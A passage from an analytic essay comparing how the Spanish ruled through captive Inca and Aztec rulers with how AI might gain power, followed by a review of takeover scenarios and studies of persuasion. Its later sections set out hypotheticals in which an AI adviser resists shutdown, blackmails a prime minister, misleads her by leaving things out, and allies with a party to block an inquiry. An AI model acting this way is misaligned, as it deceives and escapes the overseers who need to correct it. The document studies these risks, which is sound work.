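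Atahualpa was a captive ruler but not a figurehead, because he kept making decisions within limits that Francisco Pizarro set. Holding him also restricted Pizarro's movements. According to Pedro Pizarro, Francisco did not dare to march on Cuzco with so few men while he had to guard a prisoner whom so many people would fight to free.

### The execution

Diego de Almagro, Pizarro's business partner, reached Cajamarca with reinforcements in April 1533. Pizarro formally released Atahualpa from the rest of the ransom but kept him prisoner, saying it was too dangerous to let him go. In July, Pizarro had him executed.

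According to Sancho, the official reason for killing Atahualpa was that he had secretly ordered an army from Quito to attack the Spanish at night and burn their quarters. Sancho also reported that many local lords had confessed to knowing of the plan. After a debate among the officers and royal officials, Pizarro sentenced Atahualpa to be burned. When Atahualpa accepted baptism, the Spanish strangled him instead.

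Pedro Pizarro told a very different story. Under the terms of the ransom, all the treasure Atahualpa had ordered belonged to the men who had captured him, so Almagro's men would get nothing while he lived. They and the royal officials pressed for his death. An interpreter who wanted one of Atahualpa's wives helped them by mistranslating what witnesses said. Francisco Pizarro sent Hernando de Soto to look for the army. Soto found nothing, but Pizarro had given in before he returned.

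Neither version is impartial. Sancho was defending the execution, while Pedro Pizarro was shifting the blame for it from his cousin to Almagro, whose party later fought a civil war against the Pizarros. Hernando Pizarro had already left for Spain and knew only what Francisco wrote to him. Still, the evidence for the plot is weak. Earlier in the year, Indians under torture had told Hernando that an army was waiting near Huamachuco, but he went there and found no one. Soto's report is also evidence against the plot, and Pedro Pizarro had little to gain by recording that his cousin had killed an innocent man.

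The plot may not have mattered much to the decision. Atahualpa had already handed over a fortune and his best general, and with Almagro's men the Spanish were strong enough to march. Pedro Pizarro thought they could never have won the country with Atahualpa free. Soto preferred to send him to Spain.

The Spanish felt the loss of Atahualpa on the road to Cuzco. Gold on its way to Cajamarca stopped when news of his death arrived, and the Spanish later found jugs and plates from the ransom in a hut at Vilcas. The 600 baskets of gold that he had said were coming from Chile never appeared. At Huamachuco, where Hernando's party had passed safely in January, Pizarro's army could not get porters. Atahualpa's soldiers burned storehouses at Jauja, and at Vilcaconga they attacked Soto's advance party and killed five Spaniards.

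But Atahualpa's death also won the Spanish new allies. Sancho described how the people of Jauja celebrated the Spaniards' arrival and helped them hunt down soldiers from Quito, whom the locals regarded as a foreign occupying army. While Pizarro ruled through Atahualpa, he was on that army's side. After the execution, he could present himself to Huáscar's supporters as their avenger, which let him ally with a faction instead of coercing a leader.

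### Three puppets

Pizarro still wanted one Inca ruler. Sancho explained that people were used to obeying a single lord, and that without one, each local lord would go his own way and the Spanish would have to win each over separately. Pizarro chose Huáscar's brother Túpac Huallpa, who had pretended to be ill throughout his stay in Cajamarca for fear that Atahualpa would have him killed. The lords said they would obey him or anyone else Pizarro gave them. They offered him white plumes as a sign of loyalty, and about fifty of them raised the Spanish royal standard.

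The ceremony gave Túpac Huallpa very little authority. When the porters failed to appear at Huamachuco, Chalcuchima, who was travelling under guard with the army, told Pizarro that nobody respected the new ruler and offered to organise things himself. Pizarro agreed. Chalcuchima made the local chiefs lie down with their heads on stones and crushed the first man's skull before Pizarro stopped him. Pedro Pizarro believed Chalcuchima had secretly told people to withhold the porters, and that they ignored Túpac Huallpa because they feared Chalcuchima more.

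Túpac Huallpa died at Jauja that autumn. Pedro Pizarro claimed that Chalcuchima had given him a slow poison seven or eight months earlier. This can't be right, because Atahualpa had been dead for less than four months when the Spanish entered Cuzco. Sancho attributed the death to illness and reported the poisoning only as a public rumour. Francisco Pizarro then encouraged both Inca parties to expect the succession. He told Chalcuchima that he wanted Atahualpa's son on the throne, though Sancho admitted that Pizarro did not mean it. He told the Cuzco lords that they could have the man they preferred. The Spanish executed Chalcuchima before they reached Cuzco.

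The next Sapa Inca, Manco, was another son of Huayna Capac, from the Cuzco side. He had much more support than Túpac Huallpa, and at first he and the Spanish wanted the same thing. The second volume of Pedro Pizarro's *Relation of the Discovery and Conquest of the Kingdoms of Peru* describes how Manco went with Soto to drive Quizquiz's army north. Manco also used the Spanish against his own family, as Atahualpa had done. Almagro killed several of Manco's brothers to win his favour.

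Once Quizquiz was gone, Manco had little reason to keep helping the Spanish. In 1535, after Almagro had left for Chile with many of the soldiers, Manco slipped out of Cuzco by night. Juan Pizarro, another of the brothers, caught him a few miles away and locked him up. Hernando Pizarro, back from Spain, released him and tried to befriend him. Manco asked permission to fetch a hidden gold statue and came back eight days later with a hollow one. He then asked to fetch a solid one and used the trip to raise an army.

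Pedro Pizarro was in Cuzco during the siege that followed in 1536. He reported that there were 200,000 Indians, a number he got from the Indians themselves and that nobody could have counted. Fewer than 200 Spaniards were inside the city, and he thought only the 70 or 80 horsemen were much use. Fifty or sixty Cañari, a northern people hostile to Manco, helped the Spaniards. The attackers set fire to the thatched roofs with red-hot stones wrapped in cotton, but did not take the city.

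Manco's son Titu Cusi Yupanqui gave the Inca side in 1570, while ruling the independent state Manco had founded in the mountains at Vilcabamba. He blamed the revolt on the Pizarros, who had imprisoned his father and demanded treasure for his release. Pedro Pizarro described the imprisonment as a response to Manco's first escape attempt. Titu Cusi had reason to portray his father as the injured party, because he was defending his own royal claim and his family's resistance. But the demand for treasure fits how the same men had treated Atahualpa. Titu Cusi also conceded that Manco's supporters had been too weak to put Manco on the throne before Huáscar and Atahualpa died.

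Paullu, another of the brothers, lasted longest as a puppet. He had gone to Chile with Almagro, who gave him the royal title in 1537 while Manco was still at large. Paullu supplied Indian troops against Manco, changed sides when the Pizarros defeated Almagro, accepted baptism and died a rich man in Cuzco in 1549. He had good reason to stay loyal to the Spanish, because most of those who rejected their rule already recognized Manco as Sapa Inca. For the same reason, people obeyed Paullu mainly where the Spanish were already in control.

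People obeyed these rulers when they saw them as rightful, feared them or expected to gain from the alliance. A Spanish coronation alone could not give people these reasons to obey. Túpac Huallpa had a good claim by birth, but people feared Chalcuchima more. Manco had enough support to be very useful to the Spanish, and he used it to besiege them.

### Would a divided country have been harder to take?

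One explanation for Pizarro's success is that a centralised state is easier to capture because so much depends on one person. Atahualpa's months of captivity at Cajamarca fit this explanation well. He told Pizarro that no Indian in the land would move without his command. Holding him gave Pizarro the use of the Inca state's roads, storehouses and relay runners, who could carry an order from Cuzco to Quito in five days.

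The Maya are the usual contrast to the Inca. In Yucatán they lived in more than a dozen independent provinces, so the Spanish had no single ruler like Atahualpa to seize, and defeating one lord did not make the others submit. The Spanish began their conquest of the peninsula in 1527, abandoned it twice and gained control of the north only in the 1540s. Further south, the Itza Maya kept their independence until 1697.

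This comparison is suggestive, but Yucatán also had no gold or silver to attract Spaniards, and dense forest covered much of the southern Maya country. Those conditions could explain much of the delay even if the Maya had had an emperor. Political division also sometimes made conquest faster. In the Guatemalan highlands, Pedro de Alvarado defeated the K'iche' Maya in 1524 with help from their rivals, the Kaqchikel, much as Cortés had defeated the Aztecs with help from Tlaxcala.

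Peru is also an imperfect example of a centralised state. Pedro Pizarro thought the Spanish could never have taken it from Huayna Capac, who had the same roads and absolute authority as Atahualpa but whose subjects loved him. In 1532 the Spanish found a chain of command that still worked, under a ruler whom half the country hated. The chain of command made Atahualpa worth capturing, and the hatred gave the Spanish allies once he was dead. When Manco turned against them, he could use what was left of the same system to summon an army from all over the country.

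## Whether the comparison holds for AI

Even if the Spanish ruled through their captives for a time, the conquests may be a poor guide to AI. Critics of Kokotajlo's post argued that disease was the main reason the Spanish won, or that the Spanish controlled much less than the word "conquest" suggests. Holding a ruler prisoner is also very different from advising him, as an AI might.

### Disease

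Matthew Barnett, another writer on LessWrong, argued that the Spanish won mainly because of smallpox and other Old World diseases, and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. Smallpox set off the Inca civil war and ruined the Aztec army's chain of command. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases and Europeans conquered little until the late nineteenth century. If he is right, the conquests are mainly a warning about engineered pandemics.

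Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso and that the epidemics killed Cortés's local allies as well as his enemies. He also argued that the empires would have been far stronger than the Spanish even after losing 90 per cent of their strength. In his view, it would still be surprising for a small force to take a region 1,000 times its size instead of 10,000 times. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people keeps much less than a tenth of its power, because the survivors can no longer coordinate.

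The figure of 90 per cent is probably too high for the years of the conquests. Kokotajlo put the initial losses nearer to 50 per cent, and Barnett gave 40 per cent for the Aztecs. These losses are comparable to those of the Black Death, and Kokotajlo doubted that small bands of adventurers had taken over European states after it, though he hadn't checked.

The timing of the epidemics matters more than the exact death toll. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan only after the Mexica had driven Cortés out in 1520, so it can't explain how he won over Tlaxcala, entered the city or took Moctezuma captive. It surely helped him in the siege of 1521. In Peru the epidemic came before the conquest, and without it Pizarro might have found no civil war to exploit. But the chain of command that carried Atahualpa's orders to Cuzco had survived the epidemic, which was not what made his officials obey him.

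After this exchange, Kokotajlo added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. He withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories of the conquests. He probably should have kept it, because Pizarro depended on a divided empire. His better reply to Barnett was that civil wars and resentful neighbours are common, so a conqueror doesn't need an epidemic to find them.

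### Predictions checked against Prescott

In 2020, Kokotajlo published predictions about what he would find in William Prescott's 1840s histories of the conquests of Mexico and Peru. After reading the books, he scored the predictions himself.

| Prediction | Probability | Kokotajlo's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disease killed Cortés's allies and enemies in numbers within a factor of ten of each other | 80% | Yes, though Prescott gives no figures |
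| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Yes |
| Disease helped the Spanish keep control afterwards | 60% | Between ambiguous and no |
| Cortés knew more than Aztec leaders about earlier contacts between Europeans and Americans | 90% | Probably, but less clearly than expected |
| The Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spanish understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
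| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Disease helped Pizarro mostly by reducing Inca numbers and starting the civil war | 70% | Yes |
| Pizarro learned from Cortés's experience | 90% | Yes; he had interviewed Cortés |
| The Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs | 50% | Yes |

Kokotajlo wrote his predictions down first, which made it harder to pretend afterwards that he had expected whatever he found. But the test was weak. One commenter complained that the criteria were vague. Several predictions were about what Kokotajlo himself would conclude, so he could make them come true by not changing his mind. He had also credited the conquests to diplomatic cunning as well as technology, but the verdict on cunning was "unclear".

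Prescott was also writing a century before Henry Wagner questioned the story of Moctezuma's captivity. This affects the most important prediction, that Cortés could have won without disease. Kokotajlo scored it as correct on the grounds that Cortés had "ruled all Mexico for several months" before the disease arrived. That assumes the Spanish seized Moctezuma in November 1519 and then governed through him. If Brooks is right that the arrest came in April 1520, Cortés ruled for a few weeks at most.

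Kokotajlo's better evidence comes from before Cortés reached Tenochtitlan. By his count, Cortés had already won seven pitched battles against forces between five and fifty times larger than his own, and had two local states firmly on his side. Kokotajlo thought a sustained attack by either state could have destroyed the Spaniards. This supports the claim that a small force can gain power by allying with a faction, but it is not evidence about ruling through a captive.

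### How much the Spanish controlled

Some critics accepted that the Spanish had won but questioned how much control they had gained, since they left native elites in charge and often couldn't tell what those elites were doing. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one participant argued that a conqueror with such loose control can't make a state do anything new. The state keeps spending most of its revenue on its usual business, leaving little for further conquests. Another replied that Spain had extracted enough wealth from the Americas within a generation to cause inflation in Europe.

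It takes less control to extract treasure from a state than to change its policies. Atahualpa's officials sent gold to Cajamarca, but Pizarro couldn't stop Atahualpa from having Huáscar killed. An AI system that only needed a government to keep supplying electricity and computers could likewise manage with loose control, but it would need much closer control to redirect an army.

The native elites also had their own reasons for helping. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall writes that the Spaniards besieged in Cuzco in 1536 had fewer than 1,000 Andean allies at first and more than 4,000 later, after two of Manco's brothers and other nobles joined them. That is far more help than Pedro Pizarro acknowledged.

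Dominik Lukeš, who writes a blog about metaphor, went further, telling Kokotajlo that the answer to how the Europeans conquered these places is "They didn't". His earlier reading list for people who use history to argue about other things, *So you think you have a historical analogy?* (2019), summarises Restall's view that the Spanish held expanding enclaves and negotiated with the communities around them, which lost their autonomy only gradually. Lukeš agreed that Cortés and Pizarro had destroyed two empires, but said that these were recent and very unpopular, and that local allies did much of the work of destroying them. He thought people were wrongly assuming that Europeans had the same control in the 1500s as they had by 1890.

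Kokotajlo replied that by this standard Alexander never conquered Persia. He cared about how long the people of the Americas had a realistic chance of expelling the invaders. He considered them conquered once that chance was gone, even if the worst consequences took another century to arrive. He worried that with AI, too, people might keep their positions and daily routines long after they had lost the ability to change course.

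This is a good answer to Lukeš, but it makes the captures of the two rulers look less important, because people in both empires could still resist for some time afterwards. The Mexica drove the Spanish out after Moctezuma's captivity, and Manco nearly retook Cuzco more than three years after the ambush at Cajamarca. It is also hard to tell when the chance to resist has gone, except by trying and failing.

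### Captive rulers and AI advisers

The 2020 debate was mostly about whether a weak outsider can win, and much less about how holding a ruler captive compares with advising one. The comparison below is this report's own analysis.

A captive knows he is a captive, so he has a reason to work against his captors. While captive, Moctezuma secretly dealt with Narváez, and Atahualpa had his rivals killed. A leader who trusts an AI adviser has no such reason, and may carry out its recommendations more faithfully than a prisoner would. But he can also stop listening whenever he likes, provided he can still tell good advice from bad.

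An AI adviser's greatest advantage over the conquistadors would be information. Cortés followed Aztec politics through two interpreters, and Pizarro couldn't check the messages that Atahualpa sent. An AI system that summarised a leader's reports, drafted his orders and tracked how officials carried them out could know more about his government than he did. It could mislead him just by leaving things out. Ministries, journalists and foreign governments would still give him other accounts, but they would be a weaker check if they relied on the same AI system.

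Atahualpa's office also differed from that of a modern prime minister. He was worth capturing because he was a sacred ruler whose generals had no acceptable replacement for him. A prime minister shares power with a cabinet, courts and a legislature, and her party can replace her within days. Anyone who coerced her would gain fairly little and might soon have to coerce her successor. A dictator with no agreed successor is more like Atahualpa.

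But replacing the leader would do much less to dislodge an AI adviser. A new prime minister would inherit the same staff and probably the same software. After Pizarro killed Atahualpa, he had to find a new Sapa Inca, and people didn't respect the man he chose. An AI system built into the work of an office could keep its influence through an ordinary election, and each new leader would have as much legal authority as the last.

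### An example: advising a prime minister

Suppose a prime minister uses an AI system to prepare her briefings and draft her decisions, and the system is secretly working to avoid being shut down or replaced.

An AI could try to coerce a leader, for example by threatening to publish her private messages unless she signs an order giving it control of the government's data centres. She would then know that it was hostile and could resign or tell the security services, and her ministers would probably ask why she wanted such a strange order. To prevent this, the AI would have to watch her constantly and make her fear it more than she feared a scandal. Atahualpa obeyed because Pizarro could kill him at any moment. The AI would need an equally credible threat, such as the threat to a leader's life that Shulman described.

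Gaining control of a leader by advising her well would be slower and safer for an AI. Suppose its economic forecasts are better than the treasury's for two years, so she stops asking the treasury for a second opinion. She also lets it draw up shortlists for senior appointments. When she has to decide whether to replace the system, it gives her three options, all of which keep it running. She has become a figurehead on this question if she would approve anything it proposed and had no way to learn of a fourth option. She might still make her own decisions about taxes and schools.

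This could fail if a minister objected, a court blocked a decision, or the forecasts went badly wrong before an election. The system would need more than her personal trust to survive such ordinary setbacks.

An AI system could get political support by allying with a faction. Suppose the governing party is about to lose an election and the opposition has promised an inquiry into the government's use of AI. The system offers the party its best help with the campaign. The party accepts because it wants to win, just as Tlaxcala allied with Cortés because it wanted to defeat Tenochtitlan. Afterwards the party owes its victory to the system and has a reason to block the inquiry, even if none of its members wants AI to rule.

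The last two approaches would reinforce each other, because an adviser can tell which faction is worth helping and a grateful faction can protect the adviser. They also fit Kokotajlo's answer to a question about technology after his talk. He thought an AI takeover realistically "would mostly not be military".

### Recent accounts of AI gaining power

Kokotajlo's original post did not explain how AI advisers would come to give the orders. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives one answer in a detailed fictional scenario. An AI company called OpenBrain finds signs that its system, Agent-4, is working against it. Agent-4 handles the company's cybersecurity and does most of its research, and when people ask about that research, it gives needlessly confusing explanations. With a Chinese competitor two months behind, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes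 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect its own interests, and Agent-5 wins the trust of company and government leaders as an adviser.

Unlike Moctezuma and Atahualpa, the officials in this scenario are not captives. They keep their votes, and four of them vote the other way. They lose control because they depend on Agent-4 to understand what it is doing and fear the competitor more than they fear Agent-4. This is much closer to the prime minister's case than anything in the conquests. But it is a story about one possible future, and Agent-4 has a far greater advantage than the modest one Kokotajlo attributed to the conquistadors. It has the equivalent of 300,000 superhuman researchers, each thinking at 60 times human speed.

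*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power even if no AI system seeks it. The paper argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people's labour. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies and governments that keep humans in charge will lose out to those that don't. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits will also have less reason to represent its citizens. On this account, training each AI system to do what its designers intend is not enough to prevent people from losing power.

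Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on economic incentives, so it does not require an AI to seize power by conquest. It also points to a limit in the Spanish precedent, because the Spanish always needed local people to carry their baggage, grow their food and fight their wars. Andean porters could slow Pizarro's army just by not showing up. Kulveit and colleagues note that even the worst human institutions of the past relied on people. If AI systems could do that work themselves, people would lose this means of resistance, and an AI would eventually have less use for human figureheads.

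*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual accounts, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption needs defending, because people who noticed they were losing their jobs and influence might try to stop AI progress. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

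*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, is mainly about people who use AI to seize power. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI systems that can replace those people would remove an important check. In this scenario, the human leader rules and the AI is his instrument. The roles could reverse if the AI had a secret loyalty. The report focuses mostly on secret loyalties to a person, but officials would find it just as hard to detect a system that was pursuing its own goals.

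### Evidence on persuasion and advice

Experiments have begun to measure parts of this process. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK talk with one of 19 language models, covering 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more so. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had less effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

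These results suggest that an AI adviser wouldn't need a deep understanding of a leader's psychology, since supplying a lot of plausible information may work better. But the participants were members of the public having a single conversation. A head of government has staff who can check an adviser's claims, and opponents who will attack her if those claims turn out to be false.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied officials more directly in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In three experiments in the Netherlands, they gave people either an algorithm's prediction or an equivalent one from a human expert. The participants in the third were 1,345 civil servants. People did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert in any of the experiments. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because a scandal over the government's use of an algorithm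 in childcare benefits had broken shortly before.

That is mildly reassuring, but an official who trusts an algorithm only as much as a human expert may still trust it a lot. The experiment also didn't give the civil servants time to build up trust. The prime minister in the example stopped checking the AI's advice only after it had usually been right for two years.
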